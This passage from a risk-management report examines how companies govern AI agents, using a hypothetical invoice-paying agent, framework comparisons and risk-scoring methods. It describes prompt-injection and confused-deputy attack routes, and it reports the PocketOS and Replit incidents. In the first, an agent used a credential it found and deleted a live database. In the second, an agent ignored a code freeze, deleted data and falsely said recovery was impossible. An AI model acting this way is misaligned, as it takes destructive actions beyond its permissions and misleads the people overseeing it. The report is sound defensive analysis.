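Here D is the deployed agent, T its level of autonomy, O the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C the controls that contain it. A tester can try to disprove each part of the claim. At the manufacturer, C would include the $5,000 payment cap, and a tester would try to make a larger payment through the agent's account. If the payment went through, the claim would fail regardless of the policy documents.

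The autonomy level a company states for its agent can also be wrong. The scale runs from T0, an agent that can only read or suggest, to T4, an agent that acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. The manufacturer's agent pays small invoices without approval, so the company would presumably describe it as T4. It would not qualify if the cap on those payments exists only in the agent's instructions.

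The evidence for a profile can come from the company's own documents, from tests in its own systems, or from an independent assessor who runs those tests. In both worked examples, the profile expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially. Frequent renewal makes sense for an agent that a supplier can alter, but it could be expensive for a company with hundreds of agents.

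The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that companies can produce these profiles at a reasonable cost, or that good profiles predict fewer incidents. Companies would still need a management system, which, if well run, should make sure that somebody notices when the supplier has changed the model and orders a new test. AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for agents, already tries to combine the two approaches, with both an audit of the company's controls and independent technical tests.

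### OWASP's list of agent risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), released in December 2025, is the only one of the four texts that deals solely with agents. It ties most of its ten risks to a known incident or exploit. The risk descriptions below draw on it and on a summary by the software company Auth0.

| OWASP risk | What happens | Closest class of failure |
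|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Harmful action within granted rights |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | Overreach through credentials |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a component the agent loads | A familiar software risk |
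| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that lets an attacker take over a system | A familiar software risk |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted data distorts the agent's later decisions | Prompt injection |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker forges or intercepts messages | Failures spreading between agents |
| Cascading failures | One fault grows as it passes through a network of agents | Failures spreading between agents |
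| Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | Plausible but wrong work, in part |
| Rogue agents | The agent leaves its intended scope or pursues hidden goals | Harmful action within granted rights, in part |

This list is much closer to the incident record than COSO's profile, but most of it assumes an attacker. Auth0's summary describes even rogue agents as "compromised" agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe them more broadly, as showing misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and cite the Replit case. Neither description fits an agent that merges two supplier records because they looked alike. Tool misuse fits better, since the agent has used a legitimate tool destructively.

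OWASP adds a useful principle called least agency, which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Least privilege limits what the manufacturer's agent can reach, but an agent that needs access to supplier records may not need to merge them unprompted. Under least agency, it could keep the same access but propose the merger and leave the decision to a clerk.

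Security specialists wrote the OWASP list for people who build and defend software. It doesn't cover risk appetite, risk owners or reporting to the board, so somebody has to add its contents to the company's risk register. If the security team uses OWASP while finance and internal audit use COSO, each group may assume the other has covered the agent.

### How thinly the frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. In July 2026 they compared Eticas's own list of AI risks with 18 frameworks. For each category of risk, they recorded whether a framework had a close match for any risk in the category, only a weaker match, or none. Twelve of the 18 frameworks had a close match for bias and fairness, and five had one for agentic AI. The EU's AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework had weaker matches for agentic AI, and the other 11, including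 ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Generative AI Profile, had none.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to timing, because frameworks take years to negotiate, whereas companies began to deploy agents within about eighteen months. This is plausible for ISO and the EU, but it cannot be the full explanation. COSO, which was not among the 18 frameworks, published its guidance in 2026, when agents were already in use, yet its agent profile is mostly about routing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also write that all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but their own table lists AIR 2024, a set of risks drawn from regulations and company policies, as a close match.

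The "none" for ISO is also less damning than it sounds, because Eticas's agent category covers only autonomous action, tool use and interaction between agents. Attacks and unreliable output belong to other categories, where ISO/IEC 42001 and both NIST texts have close matches. Environmental impact also had thin coverage, with close matches in only four frameworks. Eticas's auditors judged the matches by hand, and the company sells audits that could fill the gaps they found. Still, their results agree with a direct reading of the texts, in which older frameworks cover bad output and attacks but have much less on what an agent does with its tools.

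### Coverage by class of failure

In the table below, "named" means that the framework identifies the failure itself, "general principle" means that a broader rule would apply to it, and "absent" means that only the overall duty to manage risk would apply. A framework can name a failure without setting a requirement specific enough for an auditor to find a company in breach. For instance, COSO names prompt injection but does not specify what would adequately protect an invoice agent from it.

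Some entries are borderline. OWASP is rated only "general principle" for plausible but wrong work because its category depends on a person being persuaded, and there might be nobody checking a batch of invoices the agent has falsely marked as matched. The ISO entries rely on the Eticas mapping. The NIST column covers the 2023 framework and the Generative AI Profile but not the October 2026 practices, which are mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

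No framework names more than four of the six classes of failure. COSO and OWASP together name all six, so a company that uses both will at least see every class mentioned.

| Class of failure | COSO guidance on generative AI | NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action within granted rights | General principle (excessive agency, under fraud) | General principle (safety) | Absent | Named (tool misuse) |
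| Redirection by prompt injection | Named | Named (information security) | General principle (security) | Named (agent goal hijack) |
| Overreach through credentials | General principle (access restrictions) | General principle (security) | General principle (security) | Named (identity and privilege abuse) |
| Plausible but wrong work | Named (hallucination) | Named (confabulation) | General principle (impact assessment) | General principle (trust exploitation) |
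| Changed behaviour after an update | Named (supplier changes) | General principle (monitoring) | General principle (monitoring) | Absent |
| Failures spreading between agents | General principle (keep small errors from spreading) | Absent | Absent | Named (cascading failures) |

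## Listing, scoring and adding up the risks

A company's own risk management process can pick up risks that a published framework doesn't name, if staff list the agents the company runs, score what could go wrong with each, compare the scores with the board's risk appetite, and work out a total for the whole company. If staff leave an agent off the list, the scores and the total will omit its risks too.

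### How agents stay off the list

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a company needs an inventory of its agents before it can explain what they do. The inventory should show which agents exist, who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. An unlisted agent is one that runs in a company without being in the inventory and without anyone's approval.

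Employees bring in some of these agents themselves. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with low-code or no-code tools. Microsoft also reports that 29 per cent of employees use unsanctioned agents for work. A buyer at the manufacturer could describe a task in plain English, connect an agent to a mailbox and have it working within hours, without filing a purchase order or IT request that would alert anyone.

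Other agents come in software the company already owns. If the supplier of its accounting package adds an agent in a routine update, the company hasn't bought anything new, so nothing prompts a vendor review.

Agents can also create more unlisted technology. A coding agent can write scripts, schedule them and install connectors to other systems, all with its user's access rights. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) argues that unapproved technology will grow exponentially once these by-products multiply faster than the company retires them. Its model contains no measured growth rates, so it does not show that any company has reached that point.

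The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) gives the best-known figures on unlisted agents, and is the full report of the survey in which 65 per cent of respondents had an agent-related incident within a year. Of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed, 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once, according to the payments news site The Paypers. Respondents most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting (51 per cent) and on AI model platforms (47 per cent), and 40 per cent found them in software with built-in automation.

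Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, as it acknowledges in its own announcement of the results. The 82 per cent figure could be too high if the survey attracted people who already had the problem, or too low because companies that never look for unlisted agents won't find any. The respondents' confidence is more revealing. Since 68 per cent were highly confident that they could see their agents, at least half of all respondents had that confidence and had still found an agent they didn't know about.

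Agents can also drop out of an inventory while they still have access to company systems. Only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they retired them fully. If the manufacturer replaces its invoice agent and deletes the old agent's entry but leaves its account open, the old agent can still release payments and the company no longer has a record of it.

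Scanning can find some unlisted agents. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on software that included 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs. Behaviour alone was a poor way to identify agents, because many ordinary developer tools also connect to a remote service and run commands. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every ordinary program that Canale and Soulis had designed to act like an agent. Their detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs.

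About one scan in three detected an agent that was active only intermittently. If hourly scans had independent chances of success, eight in a row would all miss such an agent only about 4 per cent of the time. Repeated scans would still not find an agent that runs entirely on a supplier's servers, because it leaves no trace on the employee's computer. Companies need other sources to find those agents, such as expense claims and lists of outside applications with access to company accounts.

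Some companies have not assessed the agents they do know about. Riskonnect surveyed 226 risk and compliance professionals for *The 2025 New Generation of Risk Report* (2025). Nearly 60 per cent said their companies were considering agents, and 55 per cent of that group, about a third of everyone surveyed, had not assessed the risks. However, "considering" includes companies that have yet to choose an agent and have little to assess. It is more worrying that 15 per cent did not know whether their company was considering agents, since they work in risk management.

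Riskonnect, which sells risk management software, also found that 34 per cent of senior executives said their company was not considering agents, compared with 20 per cent of directors and more junior staff. Riskonnect treats this gap as a sign of unapproved use. It might be, but the two groups may work at different companies.

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has less reason to exaggerate. In late 2025 it reviewed the use of AI at a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and concluded that governance and risk management were not keeping pace with the scale, speed and complexity of adoption (APRA, 2026). The review covered AI in general, not agents specifically. These firms are closely supervised and have large risk departments, so ordinary manufacturers are unlikely to be doing better.

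Most companies already require approval for new software, so an unlisted agent usually means that an existing control wasn't applied. But if four in five respondents discovered such agents within a year, companies probably can't rely on staff to report them. A company could instead refuse to issue credentials to any agent without an inventory entry. This would work for agents that need their own account, but not for those that use an employee's.

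### Entries that go out of date

An agent can be listed with a description that is no longer true. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) starts from banks' model inventories, which record details such as each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. These details stay the same for a conventional model until someone deliberately changes it, but for an agent they can change without any event that would prompt someone to update the entry.

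Suppose a manager at the manufacturer adds a line to the invoice agent's instructions, telling it to email suppliers about missing order numbers. The agent now writes to people outside the company, but the register still describes it as a tool for paying invoices. The agent's inputs also change whenever a supplier sends a new kind of document. Its validation status becomes unreliable if the provider updates the model overnight, because the company tested the previous version.

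Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a register that software maintains. They think adding columns for tools, model version and connections to other agents would not be enough, because people would still update them at periodic reviews and the facts can change between reviews. The software scans each agent's configuration whenever someone changes it, records the model version and a fingerprint of the instructions, and prevents the agent from running unless it has passed its tests. If one agent fails a test, the software also blocks every agent that depends on it.

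This would catch the manager's new instruction and an announced model update. It could not catch every change in inputs, since each invoice is new. More seriously, the scan covers only the files where the company stores its agents' configurations, so an agent that an employee built elsewhere would stay unlisted.

The proposal could also be disruptive. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent when its provider releases a new version of the underlying model, until the agent passes its tests again. Two days of retesting would leave the manufacturer with about 1,800 unprocessed invoices, and its managers would soon look for ways to avoid the rule.

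The only test so far is a simulation with 17 invented agents. When an agent that executes trades failed, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation confirms that the software follows the rule but doesn't show whether the rule would reduce losses.

### Scoring the invoice agent

Many companies score risks on a five-by-five grid, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Suppose the manufacturer defines a likelihood of 5 as almost certain within a year. An impact of 1 means a loss below $10,000, and each further point covers losses ten times as large. The invoice agent mishandles about 100 of its 20,000 invoices a month, and the average mistake costs $1,500 after any recovery.

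| What the risk owner scores | Loss | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mishandled invoice | $1,500 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A month of mishandled invoices | $150,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| A year of mishandled invoices | $1.8 million | 5 | 4 | 20 |

All three scores are accurate for the same agent, but the lowest would place it among the company's minor risks and the highest near the top of the register. The choice between them matters less for a clerk who makes a few mistakes a month. For an agent, a company has to set the period in advance, because otherwise the risk owner can determine the score by choosing what to count.

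The grid also leaves out speed. An employee who steals $300,000 over two years and an agent that sends $300,000 to fraudsters in one afternoon would get the same impact score. The agent would need 62 payments of $4,900, which would take little more than half an hour at its normal rate. Monthly reconciliations could expose the employee's theft at many points during the two years, but they would be too infrequent to stop the agent.

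A risk score can also leave out whether an error is reversible. If the agent pays $200,000 of invoices twice, regular suppliers will probably return the money or deduct it from their next bills. If it pays the $200,000 to a fraudster, most of the money may be gone. The two errors get the same impact score if the company measures impact by the amount paid out. A company can score losses net of recoveries or add a column for speed, and a careful risk manager would do both.

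Multiplying the average scores in a risk register can understate the expected loss when one event worsens several factors at once, even if the register has better columns. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates 500,000 runs of a customer-service agent that can move money. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and all their figures are illustrative. In 3 per cent of runs, an attack simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the reach of each failure wider. Multiplying the separate averages for these three factors gives an expected loss of $838 a run, but the true average is $1,775. Attacks account for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of runs.

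Scoring likelihood and impact on a five-by-five grid has the same weakness. If a hidden instruction makes a bad payment more likely and also sends it to an account from which nobody can recover it, multiplying a typical likelihood by a typical impact will understate the risk. Scoring attacks and ordinary mistakes on separate lines would help, but the likelihood of a rare attack would still be largely a guess because the public record contains no failure rate.

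### Scores designed for agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how widely a failure could cause harm. It does not estimate how often the agent will fail. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, so low scores on other dimensions cannot offset one serious danger.

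The questions are also easier to answer than those on the grid. The manufacturer can check whether the agent is able to release a payment, even though it doesn't know how often the agent will pay a fraudster. ARC's own example shows that the answers can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give illustrative scores for a transaction agent, which they define as one that can carry out financial or commercial actions.

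| Dimension | ARC's sample transaction agent | The manufacturer's agent on ARC's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 or 3, because nobody watches the small payments |
| Action authority | 1 (read-only or advisory) | 3, because it executes payments |
| System reach | 1 (one internal system) | 2, because it uses several |
| Blast radius | 1 (one user or a small scope) | 2, because an error affects the whole department |
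| Reversibility | 1 (fully reversible) | 2 or 3, depending on whether the bank can recall the money |

The sample agent ends up in the middle tier. Under ARC's wording, an agent that executes transactions should score 3 for action authority and go straight into the top tier. The middle tier also contains ARC's sample chatbot for company documents, while a tool that only advises people is in the top tier because it reads regulated data. Liu and colleagues call the middle tier "arguably the lowest" suitable for a customer-facing transaction agent. But the people who wrote the scale rated a payment agent as read-only, and a busy department head could do the same.

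Narayanan and Nagaraj have a different formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy (A) from 1 to 5. T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that takes irreversible actions adds 5. The cap prevents an agent with dozens of harmless search tools from outranking one that can send money.

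The manufacturer's agent reads invoices and purchase orders, edits supplier records and releases payments, so T is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8.5. Its autonomy is 4, the level at which people see exceptions but not routine actions. Even with the maximum impact of 10, R is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 27.4. The top tier starts at 28.5, so this agent cannot reach it however much damage it could do. A literal reading of ARC puts the same agent in the top tier.

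Nobody can yet say which method is right, because neither paper compares its scores with what later happened to real agents. A company could do this by scoring all its agents now and counting the incidents in each tier a year later. It could also have two people score the same agent separately, to test for the subjectivity that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Until someone runs such tests, these methods are useful mainly as checklists of questions that the five-by-five grid leaves out.

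### Comparing the score with the risk appetite

The manufacturer's board will not accept any payments to fraudsters. Suppose its risk department turns this into a rule that any risk scoring 10 or more needs further action. One mishandled invoice with a score of 5 would pass, even though the recipient might be a fraudster. The rule therefore allows low-scoring risks of a kind the board refused to accept at all.

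A small permitted probability of failure has the same problem when volumes are high. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a limit of one irreversible failure per 1,000 runs would allow 1,000 a year in a system that performs a million runs a year. The same limit would allow 240 payments to fraudsters a year across the manufacturer's 240,000 invoices.

The choice of statistic can also hide the worst losses. In the simulation, before any controls, losses exceeded about $17,000 in 1 per cent of runs and averaged about $166,000 in those runs. When Nagaraj and Lee added more review and better recovery, the threshold for the worst 1 per cent fell below their $2,500 limit, but the average loss beyond it never did. A board that saw only the threshold would think the agent was within its risk appetite.

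Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company must make it impossible for an agent to cause any irreversible failure large enough to exceed the company's risk appetite. At the manufacturer, the agent could propose new bank details, but only a separate system could activate them, after a phone call to the supplier. Nagaraj and Lee's proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop the irreversible action, and they concede that review can partly replace prevention where reviewers stop some of these actions. For the most serious losses, the appetite statement should therefore list actions that no agent may take, because a technician can turn the list into access rules and an auditor can test it.

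### Adding up fifty agents

COSO's portfolio view requires a company to consider its risks together. Suppose the manufacturer now runs 50 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail in the same month is:

P(10 or more) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 50 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents fail. If all 50 agents run on one model and a fault in that model causes every failure, all 50 fail together or none do.

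| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Months with no failures | 61% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more agents fail in the same month | About 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 100 |

A register that adds up expected losses would show the same total in both columns. Experience could also mislead the manufacturer, because failures with a shared cause can be separated by long quiet periods. With one shared cause, it would have a 55 per cent chance of going five years without a failure, and its managers might reasonably conclude that the agents were safe.

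Real agents fall between these extremes. For example, a model update that makes agents confuse days with months would affect only those that read dates. Even if only a tenth of each agent's failure risk came from a fault common to all 50, the chance of a mass failure would be about 1 in 1,000 a month, or 14 million times what it would be if the agents failed independently.

Nagaraj and Lee estimate how much money a company would need to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases. For a single agent, it would need $2,245. For 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 per agent, because good and bad runs largely cancel out. If the 256 agents share a model, it would need $782 per agent, or about $200,000 in total, compared with $39,000 for independent agents.

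They say agents on a shared model earn no credit for diversification, but this overstates their own results. The $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs, so the larger group still reduces the cost per agent considerably. Their more useful finding for a risk manager is that reviews of individual agents miss the problem. When they increased the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80, only the combined loss got worse, so no individual run breached its limit.

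Using several model providers should help when one has an outage or releases a bad update, but it may do less about mistakes that different models share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested agents in simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak models from the same company did. The study leaves open whether this holds outside those markets.

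Software written by AI shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same places. Knight and Leveson found the same with human programmers decades earlier, so the problem is not unique to AI. It still undermines the idea that a second model provides an independent check on the first.

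Models still differ in how they fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that this is true even of the model families a single provider maintains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the results against actual failures, because the number of providers can overstate diversity. The manufacturer could run 1,000 old invoices through two models. If each model misread five and the errors were independent, the chance that both misread even one of the same invoices would be about 1 in 40. Three shared errors would be strong evidence that both models tend to fail on the same invoices.

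Using different models would still not protect the company from agents that influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that agents on entirely separate models can fail together if they rely on each other more heavily under stress. Telukunta and colleagues found no product that fully covered interacting agents.

A company can at least record shared causes in its risk register. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that the inventory have separate entries for the base models, instruction templates, tool definitions and document collections that several agents use. The manufacturer could then list "model update changes how agents read dates" as one risk, name every agent it would affect, and score their combined loss. If it scored each agent separately, the same fault might appear as dozens of small risks, each below the level at which anyone has to act.

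## Access rights and separation of duties

An agent's access rights limit what it can damage. If the manufacturer's agent has no way to change bank details, a hidden instruction to change them will fail. In practice, an agent often has more access than its company intended. A loss can also occur when one agent holds two rights that would be harmless if held separately.

### How a company grants and withdraws access

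Most companies tie a person's access to their employment. A new clerk's manager requests an account, the owner of the payment system approves it, and an administrator creates it with the rights for the clerk's role. The manager periodically confirms that the clerk still needs those rights. When the clerk changes department or leaves, the personnel department tells IT, which adjusts or closes the account.

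NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue for US government systems that many companies also use, covers this cycle under account management. An older wording, which Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* reproduces, calls for reviewing accounts at least once a year. According to Open Security Architecture, the current version adds a requirement to notify account managers when users leave or transfer, or when an account is no longer needed.

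Least privilege limits what each account can do. NIST's *Least Privilege* control applies to "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", and an agent is such a process. A company that gives its agent full use of an employee's account is therefore ignoring an existing rule.

Companies often fail to follow these rules even for people. *AC-2*, from the security software company UpGuard, lists common lapses: employees keep old rights when they change jobs, programs run on shared accounts with fixed passwords, and IT hears late that someone has left. UpGuard finds that the usual problem is that the written policy isn't connected to the daily work of opening and closing accounts.

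Agents make these lapses more likely. An agent never resigns or transfers, so the personnel department has nothing to report, and a manager can change its job by adding a sentence to its instructions. If the manufacturer reviews access once a year, its agent will process 240,000 invoices between reviews. The manufacturer could also withdraw any right that the agent has not used for 90 days. This would remove an unused right to delete records, but it would leave the rights to edit bank details and release payments if the agent uses both every day.

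### How separation of duties blocks fraud and error

Two access rights can each be necessary for someone's work but dangerous when one person holds both. If the manufacturer has one clerk change bank details and another make payments, a dishonest clerk who enters a false account number needs the second clerk to miss it or join the fraud. NIST describes the purpose of this separation as reducing the risk of abuse "without collusion". It also advises companies to look for conflicts across all their systems, because one person may hold the two rights in different systems.

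Separation of duties also catches honest mistakes. If each clerk overlooks one forged bank notice in 20, and their errors are independent, both will overlook one in 400. If the second clerk trusts the first, the rate stays at one in 20.

The payments agent removes this protection if it holds both rights.

| Step | Two employees | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice arrives with new bank details | The first clerk enters them | The agent enters them |
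| Somebody checks the change | The second clerk phones the supplier | Nobody, unless the payment system requires it |
| The payment goes out | The second clerk releases it | The agent releases it seconds later |
| The log records who acted | Two names | One name, possibly an employee's |

Every step in the right-hand column is within the agent's permissions. An access report that checks each right against the agent's task would show that the agent needs both, since the company asked it to update supplier records and pay invoices.

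Dividing the work between two agents protects less than dividing it between two people. If both agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, the same hidden instruction may redirect both without collusion. A better design gives one agent the documents to read and lets it pass only the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and account number to the agent that pays. This keeps the hidden instruction from reaching the paying agent, but a forged account number can still get through, so the payment system must compare the number with details that a person has confirmed.

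### How an agent gets round the design without breaking a rule

Suppose the $50,000 account that the manufacturer's agent uses belongs to a senior clerk, who can also edit supplier records to cover for sick colleagues. The agent inherits both permissions but not the clerk's understanding of why nobody should use them on the same supplier.

People can use an agent to do things their own access rights don't allow, a problem security specialists call the confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cybersecurity agencies, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because the system checks the agent's rights, not the employee's.

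An agent can also find credentials that nobody gave it. Passwords and tokens often sit in scripts, settings files and old emails. The system that receives a token usually checks only whether the token is valid, not whether the sender had any business using it. An agent's real access is therefore:

effective access = rights of its own account + rights of every credential it can reach

An access review normally covers only the permissions of the agent's own account. If that account is read-only but the agent can open a file containing a payment administrator's token, the agent will appear harmless in the review.

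Conflicting rights can build up gradually. Suppose that in March the purchasing manager lets the agent edit supplier records so that it can correct addresses, and in June the finance manager lets it release small payments. Both decisions are sensible, but neither manager sees the other's, and the agent can now redirect a small payment and release it. An agent with 12 rights has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of rights that could conflict, and a thirteenth right adds 12 more.

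Some dangerous pairs of access rights are hard to recognise. Few companies, for example, would list the right to edit a supplier's phone number as a payment right. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has that right, and a clerk must phone the supplier before new bank details take effect. A fraudster sends one invoice with a new phone number and, a week later, another with new bank details. The clerk follows the procedure, calls the number on file and reaches the fraudster, who confirms the change.

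A rule that no account may both edit bank details and release payments would not be enough if the agent can use two accounts. The phone check works better if the payment system enforces it for every new bank account and the clerk takes the number from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the signed contract. If 60 suppliers change banks each month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls would take ten hours a month, which is very little for a company that pays 20,000 invoices.

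### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted PocketOS's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page.

The founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, an environment for trying changes before they go live, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

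PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. It could also delete volumes, which Crane says nobody at the company knew. The agent sent one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume also held the backups that PocketOS relied on. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, implies that the agent went on to delete the backups, but in Crane's account a single command deleted both the data and the backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Railway's chief executive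 told him that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's published response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including some for a single environment within one project. PocketOS's token covered its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

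Railway's narrower tokens might not have solved the problem. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data. But if the domains belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a token for the live environment, which would presumably also have allowed deletion of the live volume. None of the three token types Abdelwahab describes is limited to domains. He mentions finer permissions only for a separate sign-in method intended for outside applications.

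Cursor and the model also contributed to the loss. Crane says that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that PocketOS had added its own written safety rules. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of rules it had violated, which he calls a confession. The model generated this text after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. One rule in the list bans destructive commands in git, a system that tracks versions of code, so it did not clearly cover deleting a volume.

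| Party | What it could have controlled | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which credentials the agent could read | A token for the whole account was in a file that the agent could open | Unapplied |
| Cursor | Which commands the agent could run | Its advertised guardrails did not stop the deletion | Ineffective |
| Anthropic, through the model | How the agent responds to a problem and to written rules | The agent chose to delete storage that it had not checked | Ineffective |
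| Railway | What a token permits and how deletion works | Its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted at once | Unapplied |

The judgement on Cursor rests on Crane's account, and he had already contacted lawyers. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

This was mainly a failure to apply an existing control, since least privilege already covered the token. A narrower token or a file that the agent could not open might have prevented the loss. PocketOS doesn't deserve all the blame, because it could hardly limit a permission it did not know it had granted. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

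### The Replit deletion

On Replit, an AI agent builds and hosts software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. After nine days it deleted a live database containing, by SaaStr's count, 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

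The freeze relied entirely on the warnings, and SaaStr concluded that Replit's design offered no way to enforce it. The application also used a single database for development and live data, so the agent could damage live records while working on what looked like a test version. SaaStr had not realised that the database was shared.

Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the development and production databases to "prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change the live database.

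Denying an agent permission to write to a database is far more effective than adding another warning to its instructions. Suppose an agent obeys a written prohibition 999 times out of 1,000. Over 1,000 independent occasions to break it, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. If the agent lacks write permission, every attempt fails, whatever its instructions or reasoning.

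But the technical block has gaps. When a user publishes a new version, Replit repeats in the live database any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database. If the agent has removed a column, publishing could erase the live data in it. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard depends on the user reading the warning. Under Replit's earlier system, copied applications shared databases, and Replit did not shut these down until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the incident.

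Replit's freeze was a control that was in place but ineffective, because the agent ignored it. Separating development from live data is an old and familiar practice, but Replit had not applied it, and a customer without engineers could easily have assumed it had.

### The joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance that contains the firewall-log example. Its partners were the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance sorts the dangers of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability.

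One of its scenarios is close to the manufacturer's problem. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust what it does. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such losses happen.

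Many of the agencies' recommendations adapt ordinary access control to agents:

- give each agent its own identity, with its own keys
- keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it
- replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done
- check permission at every request, because an approval from start-up may be out of date
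- stop agents from changing their own privileges

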